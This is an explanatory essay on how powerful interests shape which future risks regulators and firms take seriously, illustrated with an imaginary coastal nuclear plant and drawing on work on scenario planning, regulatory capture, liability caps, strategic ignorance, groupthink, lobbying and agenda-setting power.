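# How powerful interests shape which future risks institutions take seriously

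## What it means for an institution to take a future risk seriously

Governments, regulators and companies prepare for some disasters but not others. They list dangers, write safety standards, pay for research and stockpile equipment, and at each step someone chooses which risks deserve the effort. Economists, political scientists, psychologists and accident investigators have asked how far that choice depends on the people who own, control or profit from a technology. An interested actor is a person, company or state body that gains or loses depending on which risks an institution recognises.

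An imaginary nuclear power plant stands on a coast where earthquakes sometimes cause tsunamis, and its owner must tell the regulator how high a wave the plant can withstand. The plant's figures are also invented, but real owners face this question. Training slides on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) design standard, IAEA's *SSR 2/1 (Rev. 1)* (2024), show an 18-metre embankment being built against tsunamis at the Hamaoka plant in Japan.

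### Five decisions behind one wave

The owner's answer is a single figure in metres. It rests on five decisions, which different people may take in different years.

Someone has to decide whether tsunamis count as a danger. Many governments guide their preparations with a risk register, an official list of dangers usually scored by likelihood and impact. If a region's register lists storms and fires but not tsunamis, nobody is responsible for asking about wave heights, and the meeting records won't show an official rejecting the question.

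Once the danger is on the list, planners have to decide how severe a version to prepare for. They write a scenario, a detailed description of one possible future, to test plans rather than to forecast. In one such scenario, an earthquake strikes offshore at night, the grid fails, the coast road is blocked, and a tsunami arrives forty minutes later. The regulator uses such scenarios to set the design basis, the most severe event that the law requires the plant to withstand. The IAEA glossary describes it as the range of conditions and events that designers take explicitly into account, so that the facility can withstand them without exceeding authorised limits. If the regulator sets the design basis at a six-metre wave, a wave of 5.9 metres would reach only the car park, but one of 6.3 metres may flood the emergency generators. Engineers call it a cliff edge effect when a small change in one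 input abruptly puts a plant into a severely abnormal state. Because of this effect, the IAEA standard requires margins beyond the design basis for the equipment that ultimately prevents a large release of radioactivity.

A stress test is a calculation of whether an institution would survive a specified bad scenario, and engineers can do the same for a plant. IAEA's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* describes such a check, in which assessors examine whether the whole installation could still perform its basic safety functions in events that exceed the design basis. A plant that passes for a seven-metre flood may fail for a ten-metre one, so whoever chooses the height largely determines the result.

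Whether a higher wall is worth building also depends on how likely the wave is. Suppose a wave over the wall would do $50 billion of damage, a higher wall costs $200 million and the plant will run for forty years. If such a wave comes once in a thousand years on average, the expected damage over the plant's life is $2 billion, ten times the price of the wall. If it comes once in a hundred thousand years, the expected damage is $20 million, a tenth of the price. The wall breaks even at once in ten thousand years. No coast has written records long enough to show how often such a rare wave comes, so the estimate rests on geology, models and judgement.

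Research could narrow the uncertainty. Old tsunamis leave layers of sand inland, which a geologist can look for if somebody pays for the survey. An owner who suspects what the survey would find has little reason to commission it, and a regulator with a small budget may not think of it. Last, somebody must pay for a response, such as a higher wall, generators further up the hill, or closure. A ministry can list the tsunami, publish an alarming scenario, fund the survey and still leave the wall at six metres. Neither "took the risk seriously" nor "ignored it" describes such a ministry well, so each of the five decisions needs to be assessed separately.

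### Scenarios and the normal course of events

Scenario planning developed in the American defence establishment. Project RAND began in December 1945 under a contract to Douglas Aircraft and became an independent non-profit corporation in 1948, according to *RAND Corporation*, a history by INFORMS, the operations-research society. The Air Force funded it under an exclusive contract, as Hughes (2011) notes in *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios*. At RAND in the 1950s, the analyst Herman Kahn described alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. According to Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, Kahn treated them strictly as possibilities and so saw no need for probabilities. *The man who saw the future*, in strategy+business, credits Leo Rosten, one of Kahn's Hollywood acquaintances, with suggesting the film term "scenario". But DeWeerd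 (1967), in *Political-Military Scenarios*, a RAND lecture, recalled a general asking for the "scenario" of a military event as early as 1944. Hughes doubts that calling Kahn the "father of the method" means much, since Kahn left no procedure that others could reproduce, and French planners around Gaston Berger built a separate tradition from 1957, concerned more with constructing a desired future than with surviving a hostile one. Kahn set up the Hudson Institute in 1961, and corporate planners, including Shell's, brought the technique into business.

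*The Use of Scenarios*, from Kahn's Hudson Institute, acknowledges that scenarios dramatise the possibilities they cover but may do little or nothing for those they leave out. A vivid scenario of a storm surge at the coastal plant could therefore draw attention away from the tsunami.

Readers usually treat one scenario, the baseline, as the normal course of events and compare the others with it. Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* describes analysts comparing an imagined goal with the current situation and its "most likely extrapolation". At the plant, the baseline is a coast that behaves as it has in living memory and a reactor that operates for its full forty years. DeWeerd sensibly advised scenario writers to explain what changed whenever a scenario differs from the present, but also reported that players in war games tend to reject any departure from the status quo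 as not credible. Together these habits put the burden of proof on the person who describes the wave and let the baseline stand without argument.

Scenario planners disagree about whether to assign probabilities to their scenarios. Opponents argue that a number makes a story look like a forecast, and that the least likely scenario sometimes deserves the most attention. Millett, who had run more than a hundred scenario projects, replied that planning teams and executives already favour the scenarios they find "most interesting", which tend to reflect company culture and wishful thinking. Assigning probabilities, he argued, would at least make them consider a likely future they dislike. This reply is weaker for rare catastrophes than for business forecasts, because the probability of a rare catastrophe is so uncertain that wishful thinking can influence the estimate instead.

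### Who gains from which wave

The plant's owner pays for the sea wall and the operator loses revenue during construction, so they and their investors have reason to prefer a low estimate of the tsunami's height. An energy ministry that has promised cheap electricity may prefer one too. A high estimate, such as fifteen metres, helps a campaign group that wants the plant shut, the firm that builds sea walls, a rival electricity supplier, and tsunami researchers who need their grants renewed. Risk inflation is overstating a danger for gains like these.

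Armed forces have reason to play down some risks, because they run dangerous technologies, and to play up others, because their budgets depend on threats. In a lecture, DeWeerd listed several legitimate uses of a scenario and one he called "far more dangerous and objectionable", which was writing it to make a particular weapons system look good. He also warned scenario writers that top military decision-makers would accept their work only so far as it matched how they already saw the world. In a later monograph on Pentagon planning, Michael Fitzsimmons attributes the trouble to uncertainty and complexity combined with the peculiarities of the department's bureaucracy. His explanation is less sinister and probably describes a more common situation.

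Much also depends on who takes part. Andersen, Hansen and Selin (2021), in *Stakeholder inclusion in scenario planning*, found no particular interest in this question in the very early works on scenarios, including Kahn's. They also criticise a common definition of stakeholders as members of the public who "own the problem", because it can miss actors who don't own the problem but have great power to change a project's direction. At the coastal plant, such a definition would include the fishing village but might overlook the finance ministry.

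When an institution recognises a danger, the owner can usually pay for a precaution, such as two more metres of concrete, and continue the activity. An unaffordable risk is harder to deal with, because the possible loss is larger than those who cause it could pay, or than society could absorb. If a nuclear meltdown would exhaust the funds of the owner, the insurers and the state, a promise of compensation is worth little. The remaining options are to make a meltdown almost impossible or not to run the plant.

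Loss of control, an outcome in which those who run a technology can no longer stop or correct it, raises the same prospect in another way. According to the IAEA glossary, "control" in English safety usage implies not just monitoring but also ensuring corrective action when monitoring shows a need for it. Operators in a flooded plant may still be able to read some of their gauges but have no working pump to switch on. Ordinary safety management relies on running a system, watching it and fixing what goes wrong, so an outcome that removes the ability to fix it also removes the case for learning by experience. The owner therefore has far more than the price of concrete at stake in keeping such a danger off the register, and opponents of the technology have an unusually strong reason to put it on.

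### Telling influence from an honest mistake

If the file shows a design basis of six metres, and the owner wanted that figure, the owner may have influenced the decision or the regulator may simply have agreed. To show influence, an investigator needs to identify an interest, a channel through which the interested actor could reach the decision, and a reason to think the institution would otherwise have chosen differently.

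An interest is easy to find. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, cite the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some. A channel of influence is harder to find, though often only slightly. The owner's engineers may have supplied the regulator's only wave model, or half the regulator's staff may hope to work for the owner. Most accusations fail on the last requirement, which is to show that the regulator would have decided differently without the owner's influence. Good evidence would be an early draft that specified nine metres, or a regulator abroad that read the same geology, had no domestic owner to deal with, and chose nine metres.

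Carpenter and Moss give an example of how easily people skip this step. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new American railroad regulator, because such a body would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Generations of scholars cited the letter as evidence that the commission served the railroads from early on. The letter shows what one well-placed lawyer expected, but not whether the commissioners did it.

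Regulatory capture is narrower than influence. It means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Carpenter and Moss add that this must happen consistently or repeatedly, and through the industry's own intent and action. They ask anyone alleging capture to give a refutable account of the public interest, to show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and to show deliberate industry action that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift. Philip Wallach, reviewing their book, called the definition exceptionally demanding and noted that they could hardly point to one uncontroversial case. Even their best candidate, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines, leaves room for doubt. Carpenter and Moss accept that such a strict test may miss real cases, but they think over-diagnosis is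 more common. The test is probably too strict for the coastal plant. If a regulator uses the owner's model because no other exists, it may accept the owner's estimate of the wave without anyone having schemed, and the village behind the wall is in no less danger.

Capture also comes in degrees. In their conclusion to the same volume, Moss and Carpenter distinguish strong capture, where regulation does the public more harm than good, from weak capture, where it still helps but less than it should, as a six-metre sea wall would where nine metres was needed. They suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture far less common.

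The same low figure could have four other causes, which an investigator has to rule out. Experts may honestly disagree, in which case those with no stake in the plant should divide in much the same way as those with one. Officials may have too little attention to spare, in which case their register should also omit dangers that no powerful party would mind seeing listed. The science may be truly uncertain, in which case new data should raise the official figure as readily as lower it. Or the regulator may have made a reasonable cost-benefit judgement, in which case it should apply the same threshold to floods and fires whose prevention costs the owner nothing. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter (2013) similarly notes that when a statistical study finds a match between an agency's decisions and an industry's wishes, the match may reflect legitimate representation, a rational weighing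 of the firms' features, or an overlap between the industry's interest and the public's. ProMarket, an economics publication, adds ideology, ignorance and the narrow mission of regulators to the possible explanations.

People dismiss dangers even when nobody lobbies them to. DeWeerd retells a story from the memoirs of General Matthew Ridgway, who in 1940 wrote a war game that opened with a surprise Japanese air attack on the fleet in Pearl Harbor. Fellow officers thought the attack too improbable to base a manoeuvre on. They had some stake in judging the danger correctly and nothing evident to gain from dismissing it. The strategy+business article gives a first-hand account of a similar case from the dot-com boom, in which a consultant presented an internet provider with three optimistic scenarios and one, called "Gruel", in which venture capital dried up. The provider would not dwell on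 Gruel, and it no longer exists. Its managers ignored a danger against their own interest, so neglect alone doesn't show that somebody profited from it.

An interested party can be right, so its interest is a reason to check the claim itself. The owner knows the plant better than anyone and may have sound reasons for six metres. The campaign group would want closure at any wave height, but its geologist may still have found the sand. When critics called military scenarios paranoid, the Hudson Institute, which earned part of its income from scenarios, answered that each one had to be judged on its plausibility. The answer was correct, though it also served the institute's interests.

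No single kind of evidence meets all three requirements of the test. Formal models can show that a rational owner would ignore a danger under stated assumptions, but not that any real owner did. Theories of power draw attention to issues that never reached an agenda, but risk explaining every such absence the same way. Experiments can isolate a cause, though usually with small stakes and participants who run nothing dangerous. Accident inquiries can obtain documents and testimony that outsiders never see, but they examine only the low risk estimates that were followed by disaster, and with hindsight. Company archives are good evidence of what managers knew and wanted, and much weaker evidence of what a regulator would have done without their influence. Analysts can compare old official scenarios with what later happened, although an error that suited an industry may still have been an honest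 one. Statistical studies cover many decisions at once, but researchers struggle to tell persuasion from agreement. The dispute over artificial intelligence can be studied while it is going on, before anyone knows which warnings were sound. Comparisons of institutional rules come closest to showing how a different regulator would have handled the same danger, but countries and agencies differ in much besides their rules.

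## Economic models: when ignoring a catastrophe pays

A low estimate of tsunami risk would save a coastal plant's owner the price of a higher wall, but the owner would lose the plant if a large tsunami came. Whether ignoring the danger pays depends on how much of the damage would fall on the owner. Economists have built formal models of this choice. Economists and philosophers of science have also modelled how group loyalty, lobbying and research funding can hide a danger. Some of the same theories imply that certain firms and agencies gain by exaggerating dangers.

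### Harm beyond what a firm can pay

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court awards against it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how much such a firm chooses to spend on care, x, before any accident happens. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), and an accident does harm h. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, careless or not, so a firm rich enough to pay h minimises the same sum. A firm whose assets y are smaller than h can lose only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y instead.

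Suppose an accident would do $1,000 billion of harm, the firm responsible has only $50 billion to lose, and a $2 billion precaution would cut the accident's probability from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution would reduce society's expected harm from $10 billion to $5 billion, which is worth the $2 billion. But it would reduce the firm's own expected loss only from $0.5 billion to $0.25 billion, so the firm declines, even if its managers accept all of these figures. The precaution is worth its price only to a firm with at least $400 billion to lose.

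Suppose a scientist offers to find out whether the accident would cost $100 billion, $1,000 billion or $10,000 billion. Society would want to know, because at $100 billion the precaution saves only half a billion and isn't worth buying. The firm loses its $50 billion in all three cases, so no answer could change its decision and it has no reason to pay for the study. It does have some reason to pay for research on likelihood, since it would buy a $2 billion precaution that cut the probability of an accident by more than four percentage points. Shavell's reasoning therefore predicts that firms will study how often their equipment fails and neglect how bad the worst failure could be.

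The shortfall also affects whether the firm takes up the dangerous activity. Without the precaution, the activity causes $10 billion of expected harm, but the firm takes only $500 million of that into account, so it would go ahead for a profit of $1 billion. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Such a firm also has little reason to buy full insurance. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium covering losses that the victims would otherwise bear.

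A negligence rule, under which the firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires, does somewhat better. If the law requires the $2 billion precaution, a firm that buys it escapes liability and saves its whole expected loss, not just half of it. The precaution is then worth buying for any firm with more than $200 billion in assets, though the firm with $50 billion still declines. Shavell treated care as effort, which leaves the firm's assets intact. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that the comparison between the two rules changes if care costs money. That makes little difference in this example, because a firm that spent $2 billion in cash would still have $48 billion to lose.

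The result assumes that the firm's decision-makers care only about its assets and that no regulator orders the precaution. Directors who fear prison or live next to the plant would take more care than the formula predicts, and Shavell mentions criminal penalties as one possible remedy. It would count against the model if poorly funded firms took as much care as rich ones doing the same dangerous work under the same rules, or if firms regularly chose to fund research into damage far greater than they could pay for.

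### The cap on nuclear liability

Sometimes a legislature sets the limit itself. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the nuclear industry must pay the public after an accident, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* credits the cap with helping to attract private investment. As of July 2025, the owners of each site carried $500 million of private insurance, and the Code of Federal Regulations still required that amount in 2026. If the damage exceeds it, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5%, which brings the total to a little over $16 billion. Congress would have to approve any payment above that total, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).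 Other countries have set lower limits, such as €1.2 billion for the operator of a nuclear installation in Belgium, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2026).

The individual owner's stake is much smaller than $16 billion. If the American rules applied to the imaginary coastal plant, insurers would pay the first $500 million of the $50 billion in flood damage. The owner would then contribute about $166 million for its one reactor, the same as an owner on the far side of the country. A flood that comes once in a thousand years has about a 4% chance of happening during the plant's forty years, so the expected cost of that contribution is less than $7 million, while a higher wall would cost $200 million. The owner would also lose its reactor, which is a much stronger reason to build the wall. The wall pays for itself if the flood would cost the owner at least about $5 billion in total.

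Price-Anderson therefore fits Shavell's assumptions closely, but this does not show that the cap makes American plants less safe. Owners need a licence to operate, and the regulator can order precautions that liability would never have led them to take. No accident has yet reached the cap. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurance pools about $71 million. Better evidence would be a finding that, among similar plants, those with lower caps spent less on preventing rare and very large accidents.

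### When knowing costs more than not knowing

In Shavell's model, a study of the worst case is useless to the firm. It becomes a burden when a court or regulator expects the firm to act on what it knows. Strategic ignorance means avoiding information because it would create a duty, cost or liability.

Imagine a geologist offers the plant's owner a free survey, with an even chance of finding sand from old tsunamis. If the sand is there, the big wave comes once in a thousand years and the regulator will order the $200 million wall. If it isn't, nothing changes. Suppose a flood would cost the owner $1 billion of its own money, so that the wall is worth $40 million to it. Finding the sand would then leave the owner $160 million worse off. Since the chance of finding it is even, the owner would pay up to $80 million to prevent the survey. For society, the same survey is worth about $900 million,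 because it offers an even chance of learning that a $200 million wall would prevent $2 billion of expected damage.

Free information cannot leave a person who decides alone worse off, because they can always disregard it. But other people will act on what the survey finds, so the owner can gain by not looking. How much the owner gains depends largely on how the law treats ignorance. An owner who never looked has a defence if a court asks only what they knew. If the court asks what a careful owner would have found out, failing to look is itself a fault, and the advantage shrinks or disappears.

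This reasoning assumes that owners suspect enough to know which studies to avoid, and that outsiders cannot easily do those studies. It predicts that owners will investigate less when they must report the findings, and will prefer research they can keep private. If a duty to report did not reduce the number of surveys owners commissioned, strategic ignorance would be a poor explanation for missing data, and a small research budget or a lack of curiosity would be a better one.

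### Denial that spreads

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models people who talk themselves out of seeing a danger, whereas Shavell's managers see it and choose not to pay for it. Members of a group work on a joint project and all receive the same news about its prospects, so nobody is copying a better-informed colleague. If the news is bad, each member either accepts it or plays it down, then decides whether to keep working. Denial comforts them for a while because they enjoy looking forward to success, but they waste effort on a bad project.

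Denial is more tempting when other people's denial makes the situation worse. In a bank loaded with bad loans, colleagues who ignore the news keep lending and deepen the losses. Anyone who accepts the truth must then also accept that the others are about to ruin the bank, which makes denial more attractive. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". Denial spreads this way when carrying on after bad news does net harm, but it tends to limit itself if carrying on still does some good. In a sales team whose product will make a small profit even in a poor market, for example, colleagues who ignore bad news work harder and everyone gains, which makes the news easier to face.

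He also derived the condition under which a group can settle into either realism or denial. Let q be the probability of good news, θH and θL the project's value after good and bad news, and 1 − α the share of each member's payoff that depends on the others. Both outcomes can sustain themselves, for people who value hope to a middling degree, if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL).

The left side reflects the temptation to be optimistic whatever the others do, and the right side reflects the harm done by the others' delusion. Take a project worth 10 after good news and −20 after bad news, with a 90% chance of good news. The left side is 3. If 80% of each member's payoff depends on colleagues, the right side is 16 and the group can get stuck in denial. If only 10% of the payoff depends on colleagues, the right side is 2 and the group cannot get stuck this way.

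Rare disasters in profitable technologies fit this condition well, because a good outcome is likely but a bad one would be terrible. The people most exposed are those who cannot easily leave because their pensions, skills and reputations are tied to one organisation. Bénabou found that worse news can push a previously realistic group into denial when its members' fates are closely tied, but makes looser groups more realistic. Attitudes also tend to spread from managers to workers much more than the reverse, because a manager's mistaken optimism hurts workers badly, while a worker's does the manager little harm. If the head of the coastal plant refuses to think about tsunamis, the engineers may sincerely stop worrying without anyone ordering them to.

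Bénabou cited a study by Cheng and colleagues of the American housing bubble that separates sincere denial from cynicism better than most studies do. Mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries, to buy a house at the peak, and they were slower to sell as prices fell. Managers who privately expected a crash are unlikely to have done this. The rest of his evidence on organisations was mainly case studies and official inquiries, and he acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated belief at the level of a whole firm or market.

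Bénabou's model assumes that people can partly choose what to remember or dwell on, and that they value hope for its own sake. Laboratory work gives these assumptions some support. In two experiments, for example, a significant fraction of participants paid to avoid learning exactly how they ranked for intelligence or looks. The model would be less plausible if employees who could easily leave were as blind to danger as those who could not, or if workers generally stayed realistic under deluded managers who could ruin them. Internal memos that calmly describe the danger would support Shavell's explanation instead.

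### Few winners and many losers

Neither model explains why the people at risk don't force the firm to act. *Collective Action* (Olson, 2008) summarises the answer Olson first published in 1965. Each member of a group has little reason to work for a shared interest, because everyone enjoys the result whether or not they helped. If two large firms share a tax break equally, each gets half the benefit of any lobbying it pays for, and the two can bargain over the cost. If a million people share the benefit, each gets a millionth, and one person's refusal to help has no noticeable effect on the others.

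Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $10 billion and spare 100 million people $50 billion of expected harm. Each company would lose $2 billion, so it can justify spending heavily on lawyers and lobbyists. Each citizen would gain $500 on average, mostly as protection against something that will probably never happen, and is unlikely to read the draft rule. The companies may defeat the rule even though it would do five times as much good as harm. Olson added that large groups can organise if they have "selective incentives", which are rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who don't, such as a job that requires union membership. People who might one day live downwind of an accident have no such incentives, and the future victims of a slow disaster may not have been born yet.

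Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) applied similar reasoning to government. The state can tax, prohibit and compel, which makes it useful to any industry that can steer it. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Firms with enough political power would seek subsidies, limits on new competitors, action against substitute products, and fixed prices. He observed that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

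Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, a rule with an obvious safety purpose. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight, farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones, and the public had an interest in protecting weak roads. Stigler compared 48 states and found higher limits where farms had more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer and trucks threatened the railways less, and where more of the roads had good surfaces. These three factors explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. For six-wheel trucks, the effect of road quality was too weak to distinguish from chance. The railways' influence was clearer in Texas and Louisiana, where limits differed in a way that road damage could not explain. Trucks that served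 one railway station could carry a payload of 14,000 pounds, but trucks that served two or more, and so competed with the train, could carry only 7,000 pounds.

The truck study shows interests shaping the details of a rule, but Stigler's general claim was broader. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of five core weaknesses in his article. Stigler accepted that some regulation burdens the regulated industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but held that his theory explained these exceptions too. A theory that explains both outcomes can be tested only if we specify in advance which groups are well organised. Applied strictly, Stigler's theory assumes that organised groups win and that officials respond to whoever organises. If scattered, unorganised citizens repeatedly defeated a few rich companies over rules that cost those companies heavily, that would be evidence against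 it.

### Honest results, chosen selectively

Lobbying may not be needed if officials already believe that the danger is small. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argued that industry money can bias a whole field without corrupting any researcher. They began with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which many cardiologists expected to prevent heart attacks. Some researchers, led by a group at Harvard, wanted to test whether patients lived longer, which took years. Others measured only whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look effective. Companies funded researchers who already used the quick measure, and who then published more, organised conferences and sat on official panels. When one of them, Robert Winkle, found a potentially deadly side effect and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled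 his contracts. A large trial eventually found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

To rule out unconscious bias as the explanation, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers whose beliefs the money could not affect. The researchers compared two treatments, one slightly worse than the other, using methods that differed in how good they made each treatment look. An industry funded the researchers whose methods favored the worse treatment, which let them run more trials. Occasionally a researcher left, and the replacement was most likely to learn the methods of a productive colleague. Even modest funding made the group less likely to settle on the better treatment. When all the researchers used the same method, funding had no such effect, because the industry had no different methods to choose between.

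An independent public funder made matters worse if it rewarded the most productive researchers, because industry money had made some of them productive. The funder helped when it ignored industry-funded work. A regulator that consults the most published tsunami experts could therefore be relying on reputations that the plant owners helped to build, even if every expert is honest.

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models two tactics that the tobacco industry used after research linked smoking to cancer. In the model, scientists test an uncertain option that is in fact slightly better than the familiar one, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Policymakers start out sceptical, run no tests and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist also sends them every genuine result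 that happens to favour the worse option. In many runs, the scientists became nearly certain that the uncertain option was better, while the policymakers became nearly certain that it was worse.

The tactic works because small studies often point the wrong way by chance. If the better option succeeds 55% of the time and the familiar one 50%, about 26% of studies with ten trials will show the better option failing more often than it succeeds. That share falls to about 13% with a hundred trials and less than 0.1% with a thousand. A propagandist who funds studies can also exploit this by splitting 1,000 trials into 1,000 single-trial studies, then publishing the roughly 450 failures and withholding the roughly 550 successes. A single study of all 1,000 trials would almost certainly give the right answer.

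Weatherall and colleagues found that a propagandist was often more effective when passing on other people's results than when producing new ones. Passing on results is also cheaper and harder to detect. Policymakers did better when they consulted more scientists and when the scientists ran fewer, larger studies. Adding scientists to the field could backfire if each policymaker still listened to the same number, because the extra research mostly gave the propagandist more misleading results to choose from. Policymakers who relied on an impartial journalist who reported one result from each side still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if they had seen all the results.

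Both models depend on trials that researchers can repeat. Meltdowns can't be repeated this way, so the models apply best to the inputs to a catastrophe estimate, such as how often a pump fails or how old a layer of sand is. The 2018 model also assumes that policymakers take each result at face value, whoever sends it. It would count against that model if officials who received an industry's selection of studies ended up no more mistaken than similar officials who didn't. It would count against Holman and Bruner's model if a field in which everyone used the same method still drifted towards its sponsors' preferred conclusions, because selection could not have caused the drift. Weatherall and colleagues accept that a simulation cannot establish what the tobacco companies achieved, and they rely on the historical record for that.

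### Reasons to exaggerate

The economist Bruce Yandle joined a White House price-stability council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to have to explain to officials how costly their rules were, but many of them already knew, and industry representatives were sometimes afraid he would get the rules removed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained this using the example of laws that closed American bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, which gave the laws a respectable public purpose. Bootleggers supported them because they profited from having no legal competition on Sundays. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer.

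Safety rules can divide an industry in the same way. Suppose a licence costs every firm $100 million a year. A company that sells 100 million units pays $1 a unit, while a rival that sells 5 million pays $20. If the rival closes and the large company earns an extra $150 million a year, it gains $50 million a year after paying for the licence, even if the licence never prevents an accident. The large company therefore has a motive for risk inflation and benefits from talking about the danger often. The economist Sam Peltzman gives two real examples, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far better than small ones, and many smaller banks disappeared after the American financial reforms of 2010. Peltzman allows that such rules may still do good on balance.

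Public agencies may have a similar motive. If a legislature gives more money and authority to the agency responsible for a growing threat, its officials gain from describing the threat as large. They also expect more blame for missing a disaster than for preparing for one that never comes. Yandle adds a career motive: government lawyers and economists will tend to bring cases against an industry if doing so can raise their future earnings. But he also cites research in which the Federal Trade Commission's actions closely tracked the political make-up of the congressional committees that oversaw it. An agency supervised that closely cannot simply exaggerate a threat to get more money. The theory that agencies exaggerate threats to increase their budgets assumes that legislators cannot check their estimates. There would be less support for it if agencies with nothing to gain rated the same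 dangers just as highly.

Exaggeration and neglect are both hard to expose when the disaster is rare. If the true annual chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% and an agency puts it at 1%, the chance of a decade without a disaster is 99% under the true figure and 90% under the inflated one. Ten years without a disaster are therefore very weak evidence about which figure is right. An owner who claims 0.1% when the true chance is 1% is equally hard to prove wrong until the disaster happens.

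A large incumbent may have reason to describe the same danger as grave when the proposed remedy is an expensive licence, and as speculative when the remedy is unlimited liability or closure. The remedies it supports are therefore more revealing than what it says about the danger. Yandle's theory predicts that established firms will favour rules that cost their rivals more than themselves, such as high entry requirements or exemptions for existing plants. A firm that campaigned for a rule that burdened it more than its competitors, and gave it no other advantage, would be a counterexample. The theory also requires Baptists, people with a sincere concern that the public already shares, so finding a bootlegger in the coalition is not evidence that the Baptists are wrong.

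## Theories of power and organisation: how risks are kept off the agenda

Olson and Stigler explained who tends to win a dispute over a safety rule, but many dangers never lead to one. If nobody has ever proposed a higher sea wall, the plant's owner has no need to lobby against it, and a researcher who studies votes and hearings will find no trace of the owner's influence. In the 1950s, American political scientists began arguing over whether power can work without an open dispute. Sociologists later described organisations that lose sight of a danger even though nobody powerful wants them to.

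### Issues that never come to a vote

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, studied who got their way in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban renewal, school desegregation and party nominations. Different people prevailed on each issue, and he concluded in 1961 that no single elite ran the city. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, objects that Dahl looked only at groups whose complaints got through, and not at those who tried and failed. E. E. Schattschneider had argued more generally in 1960 that every organisation makes some conflicts easy to pursue and others hard. He called this the "mobilization of bias" and wrote that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." A nuclear regulator with a department for earthquakes and none for tsunamis has such a bias, whatever its staff want.

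*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) described how people use such biases in "nondecision-making", the practice of confining decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and procedures. A year earlier, Bachrach and Baratz had called this the second face of power, the first being victory in an open dispute. A nondecision excludes an issue before anyone votes or rules on it. In a later book they added that opponents can also cripple a demand after officials have accepted it. At the coastal plant, a fisherman might keep quiet because his son works there, a council clerk might rule that sea walls are a national matter, or a ministry might agree to a survey and then give it no budget.

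Fear of a reaction can have the same effect as an actual threat. Bachrach and Baratz give the example of a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass. All of them become law, yet the president has little power over Congress. Similarly, if an owner obeys every order from a regulator, the regulator may be strong, or it may issue only orders the owner will accept.

Under pressure from critics, Bachrach and Baratz conceded that an investigator must find a grievance, open or hidden, before alleging a non-decision. If there is none, the investigator should presume that people agree. Lukes rejects this presumption, arguing that the powerful can shape what other people believe and want so that no grievance forms. This became known as the third face of power. Villagers who have heard all their lives from the owner's guides and the local paper that the sea wall is safe will have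 no grievance about it.

The second face mainly explains why a danger never gets onto a register, and sometimes why a promised response never arrives. The third also explains why people think a disaster unlikely. Neither requires people to conspire, but Lukes does require that the powerful could have acted differently and could have found out what they were doing. On his account, a company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over its customers even if its scientists don't know of the danger, because they could have checked. Cigarette makers exercised no such power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. The plant's owner, who could have paid for a survey of the sand, is in the same position as the drug company.

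### Two steel towns

Matthew Crenson tried to study a non-decision directly in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes retells. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, had similar populations and equally dirty air, but East Chicago passed a law against the pollution in 1949 and Gary did not do so until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, and the city had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation when it passed its law.

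Crenson found that US Steel rarely intervened in Gary's discussions of air pollution. For years the issue didn't come up because people expected the company to be a formidable opponent. When campaigners did approach its executives, they agreed that air pollution was terrible but took no position on a law. "If only there had been a fight," one campaigner recalled, "then something might have been accomplished!" An open refusal would at least have given the newspapers something to report. Gary took up the issue largely because the state or federal government threatened to step in, and even then US Steel influenced the law's contents without campaigning.

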